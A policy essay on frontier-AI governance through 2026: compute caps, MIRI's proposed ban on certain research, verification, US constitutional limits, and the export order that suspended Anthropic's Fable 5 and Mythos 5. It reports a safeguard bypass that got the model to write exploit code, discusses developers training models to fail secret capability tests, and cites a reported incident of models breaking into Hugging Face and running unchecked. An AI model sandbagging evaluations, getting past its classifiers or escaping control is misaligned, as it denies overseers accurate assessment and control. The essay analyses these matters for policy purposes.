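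The July version of the FRONTIER Act took a similar approach but defined the relevant harm. A "catastrophic risk" was a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Each large developer would still have set its own thresholds for the abilities that could lead to such an incident, and an outside organisation would have assessed them. A definition of harm is more useful to a court after a disaster than to a tester, who has to work out how a score on a biology exam relates to 50 casualties.

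Other federal proposals would take the decision away from the company. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and that licensed private organisations would do the testing. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. Executive Order 14409 already lets the National Security Agency's director decide which models are covered frontier models. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

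## Proposals to restrict AI research, 2025 and 2026

The AI laws passed since 2023 apply to models and the companies that train them, and leave researchers free to discover and publish better training methods. Some researchers now want governments to restrict that work too, because each improvement lets a developer train a more capable model without crossing a limit on computation.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

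The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters could stay in private hands.

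Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips, working at half their top speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. That makes an illegal run on private chips impractical, but only if training methods do not improve. They write that the computation needed for a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. The table shows what happens if that rate continues.

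| Years after the limit is set | Time for 16 chips to match an original 10²⁴ run | Chips needed to match it in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9 days | 0.2 |

After three years, inspectors would have to look for single chips to maintain the original level of protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

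The threefold rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. At the slow end, the wait for 16 chips would take more than six years to fall to nine days. At the fast end, it would take about two and a half years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate of 3.22-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.54 to 6.75, based on the falling price of running open-weight models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly, a method it describes as quite unreliable, and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold.

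Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gain came from two changes, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Very small models gained far less than large ones, but they used only around 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of what 16 H100s can do in a week. The result therefore doesn't imply that a small hidden cluster would gain less. If progress comes in sudden jumps, inspectors would have little warning that their limits had become too loose.

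*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even a compute cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. An American pause alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The draft sets these limits on training:

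| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The top limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in American state laws. Those laws mostly require reports and safety measures. In the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

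Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. They set the compute limit low to allow for better algorithms, but that margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match its performance in December 2026 with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the limit.

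The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose models, if they greatly increase ability or greatly reduce the computation needed
- ways of training across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would sort this research into "controlled" work, which they would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Like the Atomic Energy Act, the proposal would control information on a whole subject. It would also set a capability threshold for training.

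People could keep using existing models. Scientists could develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work did not advance general abilities. Officials could permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

A technical body would revise the thresholds and the categories of research. Its director-general could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Changes could be made much faster than under the Wassenaar Arrangement, where they take a year or more. But the compute limit has to fall every year to stay equally strict, so either government could weaken it by vetoing a cut.

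### The precedents MIRI cites

Scher and colleagues use precedents to show that countries can adopt a mechanism, but they state that this does not prove the mechanism would work for AI.

| Precedent | What they use it to show |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | A government can restrict a subject in advance, and needs an agency to settle the boundaries |
| Deemed-export rules and the Invention Secrecy Act | The United States already has legal tools for containing research |
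| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Scientists may agree to limit their own work, as biologists did with some experiments on recombined DNA |
| International Science and Technology Center, 1994 | Paid civilian work can keep experts, in this case Soviet nuclear scientists, out of weapons projects |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, and START I, 1991 | Countries will accept limits below what they already have |
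| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | A number, here 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests, avoids disputes over wording |
| Protocol on blinding laser weapons | Countries can act against a dangerous new technology early |

The arms treaties are the strongest evidence that rival countries can agree on numerical limits, but they limited ships, missiles and explosions, which other countries could count or detect. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues note, and an idea on a researcher's laptop is even harder to detect.

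The precedents for controlling research are weaker. The Asilomar biologists set voluntary rules for risky experiments and continued their other research. American export rules exempt published material, so they could not stop a researcher from posting a new training method online. The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to what MIRI wants, but secrecy was not the only barrier to building a nuclear weapon, since a country that learned a secret still had to obtain uranium or plutonium.

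### Checking whether countries obey

In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) listed 28 measures that could give governments more confidence that others were obeying a research ban. Scher estimates that the people who matter to frontier research number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview and keep track of.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most likely to find a secret project. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Resident auditors at known AI companies could read research plans, and AI tools there could screen code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets.

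Inspectors at large computing sites would check training code for unfamiliar methods. A hidden team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips but need thousands more to use it. If it rented them at a monitored site, inspectors could spot the new method in its code. The check would fail if the team had its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

Small experiments are nearly as difficult. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a researcher could legally own all the hardware needed to break the research ban. The main mitigating factor is that many ideas work in small tests but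 fail at scale, so a serious project would eventually need more chips.

AI could remove the other bottleneck, the need for skilled people. Scher writes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only computing power, and there are no human researchers to interview and none who might resign. In November 2026, METR found that AI help had probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this change has begun.

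Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Even 10% of the previous effort could matter if it went into secret projects with AI help. Scher also warns that officials could use the same measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

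Monitoring also has to keep up with the supply of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while computing power keeps growing. This growth lets a secret project reach the level of AI at which development paused sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why cheap monitoring matters as much as the initial deal.

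### What American law would allow

In September 2025, Mark and Scher examined how US courts would treat licensing AI models and classifying AI research. They think licensing is much easier to defend. If the First Amendment covers models at all, a licence is an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts can accept if it has the safeguards that the Ninth Circuit panel found missing from the encryption rules. The government would also have to justify any refusal.

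A licence that depended on what a model could output, such as instructions for a biological weapon, might face a stricter test, in which the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States, so a court might also accept a rule aimed at a future danger from AI.

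Classifying research would be a "classic" prior restraint, subject to the much stricter Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher note that in the *Progressive* case the government could point to what nuclear bombs had already done, whereas nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

MIRI's own argument makes this test harder to meet. MIRI's first worry about research is that improvements steadily accumulate. A paper that cuts the cost of training by 10% does no immediate harm, but about ten such papers, if their effects multiply, would cut it to about a third, which is a whole year's gain. A judge who considered each paper separately would have little reason to stop any of them.

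Both policies would need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher found no agency that has such permission for AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think the Act might support a requirement to report large training runs, but probably not a ban on publishing research or model weights.

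Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model for the new law, with faster procedures. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting drafting. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it would halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. The exemption would save months, but it would also remove the public comment period, when outsiders can tell an agency that its definition covers harmless work, as security researchers did with the intrusion-software proposal in 2015.

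### Leaks, trust and broad definitions

Critics of AI secrecy often start with the atomic bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) studied the wartime projects for insights into later technologies. In Hatz's summary, Ord argues that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if it were as secure as Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory. Rivals would stay close behind, so a leading team that left its safety work until the end would have almost no time for it.

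Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb and information on enriching uranium. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that this probably sped up the Soviet program only slightly, since the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without the stolen information. On that view, even perfect secrecy would not have protected the American lead for long.

Ord's argument is strongest against a country that hopes to win a race by keeping secrets. MIRI wants to stop the race, which would leave fewer new ideas to steal. But its proposed agreement would still have to keep existing methods from spreading, and Scher concedes that these are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Secrecy would delay covert projects at first but would not give lasting assurance.

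Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the failed attempts between 1944 and 1951 to place nuclear technology under international control. According to Hatz, they argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to think through its decisions and can destroy the trust that cooperation requires. They argue that excessive secrecy helped cause the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work.

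MIRI's draft partly addresses this objection. The United States and China would receive everything the technical body learned, and inspectors from both countries would visit computing sites, so the two governments would keep fewer secrets from each other than they do now. Safety researchers could lose more, because although the draft allows safety evaluations, a researcher studying how a model works may find a more efficient way to train it, and could then be unable to publish the result or have other scientists check it.

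There is little historical evidence that countries would keep a promise to restrict AI research. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2025) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Promises without inspections have failed badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

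Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, so leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. They acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025. Their reply also depends on both governments reaching a similar view of the risk, because a leader who thought the danger was small and the military advantage large would still have a reason to cheat.

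The last objection is that a ban would also restrict harmless research. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need changing to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They exempt particular applications to keep the research ban narrow, but a discovery made for one application can also be useful for general-purpose AI. Suppose a team that designs drugs finds a way to train any neural network in half the time. Its project is legal, but publishing the method could break the agreement. Under the draft, governments would set up secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries. Researchers could also ask the technical body where the boundary lies, but this team would already know the method by the time it thought to ask.

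## Export licences for access to AI models: the 2026 Fable and Mythos order

The proposals to restrict AI research have not been adopted, but in June 2026 the US government used an existing export law to cut off access to two finished AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers only sent requests to the models and read the answers, and the Commerce Department had not previously treated this kind of use as an export.

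### From the Mythos release to the June order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave only a few organisations access. President Trump had promised to free AI from government constraints, but by May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of such models before release.

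A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Its safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological work included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who tricked them into allowing slightly more than intended would usually get help only with low-risk work.

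Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports in general terms that the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told the government what its researchers had found.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The company had roughly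 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A few approved partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
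| 1 July | The general public | A set of US organisations, with talks under way on adding others |

The exemption of 26 June also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days. DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

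Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts legitimate coding and debugging more often.

### The dispute over the danger

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of what led to the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed minor, already known flaws.

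Anthropic later tried the code demonstration on eight other models, and all eight reproduced it, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If this result is right, the order failed the old foreign availability test, because a foreign hacker could have got the same help elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its own evidence.

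The comparison also leaves out a reasonable worry. Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. An official who learned of one small gap in them could not know at once whether somebody would widen it. That uncertainty would justify urgent testing and perhaps a short pause. It is harder to see why it justified an indefinite worldwide ban with no stated reason, particularly as Anthropic says government testers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

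Some observers suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. However, the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, which suggests the concern was not simply invented. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release, though they did not send it a comparable order.

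There was no agreed scale for judging such a bypass. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score close to zero for added ability.

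### The two legal powers

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

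The first power requires an interagency process and public notice. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department could answer that Congress allowed interim controls because some threats cannot wait for public comment, but that answer would be more convincing if officials had explained the threat.

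Officials already use the second power in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they regularly send is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters are private and take effect immediately. The June letter was new because it covered every foreign person in the world.

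### Whether a model is controlled technology

Export law defines "technology" roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that the model weights come closest to meeting this definition. But the control list no longer had an entry for weights, because the Trump administration had abandoned ECCN 4E091. The letter also named the models without specifying the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel and notes that Lutnick did not identify which controlled items the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

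The missing list entry does not settle the matter, since an is-informed letter can also cover unlisted items. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order suggests that Anthropic could instead rely on the exemption for published software. That exemption fits Fable poorly because, although millions of people could use the model, Anthropic had not published the weights and customers had no copy to pass on. It would be much more useful to the developer of an open-weight model.

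Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which the controlled technology is the model's answers. Suppose a user in Moscow asks for help building a tool that delivers intrusion software, and the model writes detailed instructions. Those instructions might be controlled technology even if the model is not, because they could supply what someone needs to develop a controlled tool. A poem or a tax calculation from the same model would not be controlled. The theory could therefore support requiring a licence for certain answers, which Fable's classifiers were already supposed to block, but it does not easily support requiring one for every answer.

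### Whether answering a prompt is a "release"

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to correct some code, the model processes her request on a server. She receives the corrected code but not the model's weights, which stay on the server.

Her access counts as an export of the model only if the department treats it as equivalent to receiving the model. The department's past guidance supports the opposite view. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau said that remote use of software was not an export if the provider did not transfer the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, the bureau also explained that a "release" has to reveal the technology, so theoretical or potential access does not count.

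The same question arises inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule also depends on a release. A French employee of an American company who only chats with Fable in New York has probably received nothing that the rule covers, but a French engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably has. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restrictions after two weeks.

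The department's best argument rests on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, the department can argue that access to the model amounts to a gradual release of it. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy Claude.

The Harvard essay compares distillation to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps, but distillation can be far easier than reconstructing source code, as DeepSeek's small models showed. A stronger reply is that distillation takes a great many queries, so the risk could justify limits on bulk use or on access by rival laboratories without stopping a Canadian programmer from asking a question.

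### Why every country was included

The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order applied equally to citizens of Britain, Japan and Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

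The order became effective against a Russian intelligence officer using a false identity only because Anthropic shut out Americans as well. The department could defend the wider rule as a precaution, because such an officer could evade a ban limited to Russia by opening an account in another country. But the officer could evade the wider rule just as easily by pretending to be American, since a company that cannot tell a Russian from a Canadian cannot tell either of them from a US citizen.

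Other laws would have caused their own problems. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, so they seem better suited to controlling remote access. But the emergency powers law behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

The department's best case combines a broad statute, a model with serious hacking abilities, a reported gap in its safeguards and the lack of any other quick legal tool. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible". That seems right for the model's weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers. The claim that every conversation with a foreigner is an export is much weaker, because the department's own published guidance counts against it.

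### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export and emergency laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), and that the models are protected informational materials. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcing the order.

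Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. There is no reported ruling on whether it was lawful, and the government can now argue that the judge has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick can send another letter at any time. The Supreme Court may never rule on remote access, just as it never ruled in the 1990s encryption cases.

### The threshold in Executive Order 14409

The threshold in the June executive order triggers a much milder measure than the export order. If a model scores at or above the level the NSA's director sets for a "covered frontier model" on the classified cyber test, the government invites the developer to let officials examine it before others get access.

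The White House order's 30-day limit on that examination applies only to the government's own access, before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and they might include the operators of power grids or banks. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

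Developers face no penalty for declining to take part. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or trusted-partner status of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may still decline, leaving gaps, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

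The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days after the order, which disclaims compulsory licensing. Critics see a flat contradiction. The two did conflict as policy, but they are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including export law.

### The unpublished August framework

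The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

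Most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One said the definition amounted to officials telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

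The framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports an explicit statement that nothing in the framework should restrict them after release. One practical reason is that the review depends on cooperation, and Chinese developers of leading open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen have little incentive to cooperate with the NSA. Another is that the government cannot recall a file that people have already copied.

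The best argument against the exclusion is that a review before release is most valuable for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and other critics thought the exclusion would help Chinese companies. The administration had considered other measures against those companies, including trade restrictions, but had not chosen one as of August.

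### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a preview limited to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cites an account in The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer".

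Officials wanted time for intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. This is a sensible reason for a staggered release. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a few weeks' head start lets defenders fix some of them. But the benefit depends on who gets early access, and nobody published the criteria for approving customers. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

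OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and the best route to a wider release. It also said that such reviews were not sustainable.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that these events amount to licensing without a law, and that OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the generally pro-market R Street Institute also called the system a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

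A licence normally requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalises it for acting without permission. The Fable order did both. For GPT-5.6, officials approved customers and later the full launch, but they had not announced a penalty for refusing. Whether OpenAI had a choice depends on what it expected to happen if it refused. The timing makes the critics' explanation likely, though OpenAI also had its own reasons to be cautious and to stay on good terms with a large customer.

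The critics mainly fear favouritism. Without published criteria, an official could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The Center for American Progress gives no example of this happening under the framework, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also objects on free-speech grounds.

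Network defenders complained that the shutdown took a powerful tool away from them as well as from everyone else, and Axios reported that it weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew a model over every narrow bypass of its safeguards, no leading company could release anything, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. Officials could reply that attackers benefit from the same access. Neither side has published figures for the attacks prevented or the flaws left unrepaired during the 18-day shutdown.

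### Secret tests and public rules

A government has good reason to keep the contents of a capability test secret. If the NSA's test had 100 hacking tasks and covered any model that completed 60, a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving its other abilities intact. The model would score zero but be just as dangerous. Publishing the tasks could also teach attackers new methods.

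Publishing only the number 60 would do much less harm, because the developer would still not know which tasks to fail. It could train the model to do badly on anything that looked like a test, but it could do that even if the number were secret. Developers also have less reason to game the test while the review is voluntary, since they can decline it. Gaming would become a bigger problem if a high score led to a ban.

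Keeping the level secret harms competition, because a large company that asks the government about several models will gradually learn roughly what the level is, while a small company with its first powerful model has no earlier answers to learn from. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers already worry that safety rules shaped with a handful of large firms will entrench those firms.

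The risk of someone gaming the tests does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. Knowing who selects trusted partners, how long a review lasts or how to challenge a mistake would not help anyone cheat on a test. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that the government was not going to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified, but gave no reason for that policy (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The government could publish the procedure and the kinds of ability it tests while keeping the individual tasks secret, as an examination board publishes a syllabus but not the questions.

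### The position in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also said it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Anthropic has continued to release its models in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In November the company put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale through its own services and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The June restrictions on the original models are gone, but the Commerce Department can still send another is-informed letter without warning.

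The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the legal question by letting the department control remote access to items already subject to export rules. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has. Under the bill, officials would still have to show that a model is such an item. Mayer Brown suggests that they could do this publicly by listing models with specified technical characteristics in a temporary control category, so that every developer would know the limit.

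Other bills deal with emergencies. Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of frontier models to be able to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. CyberScoop doubts that kill switches would be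 such a simple solution.

A power that applies only after a catastrophe would not have covered Fable, because the government acted on a reported weakness before any known attack. The revised FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering such a case, because it would let officials block dangerous models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power shortly before the June order, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, if officials disclose how they use it and companies can challenge them in court. It suggests that Congress might also be able to overrule a restriction.
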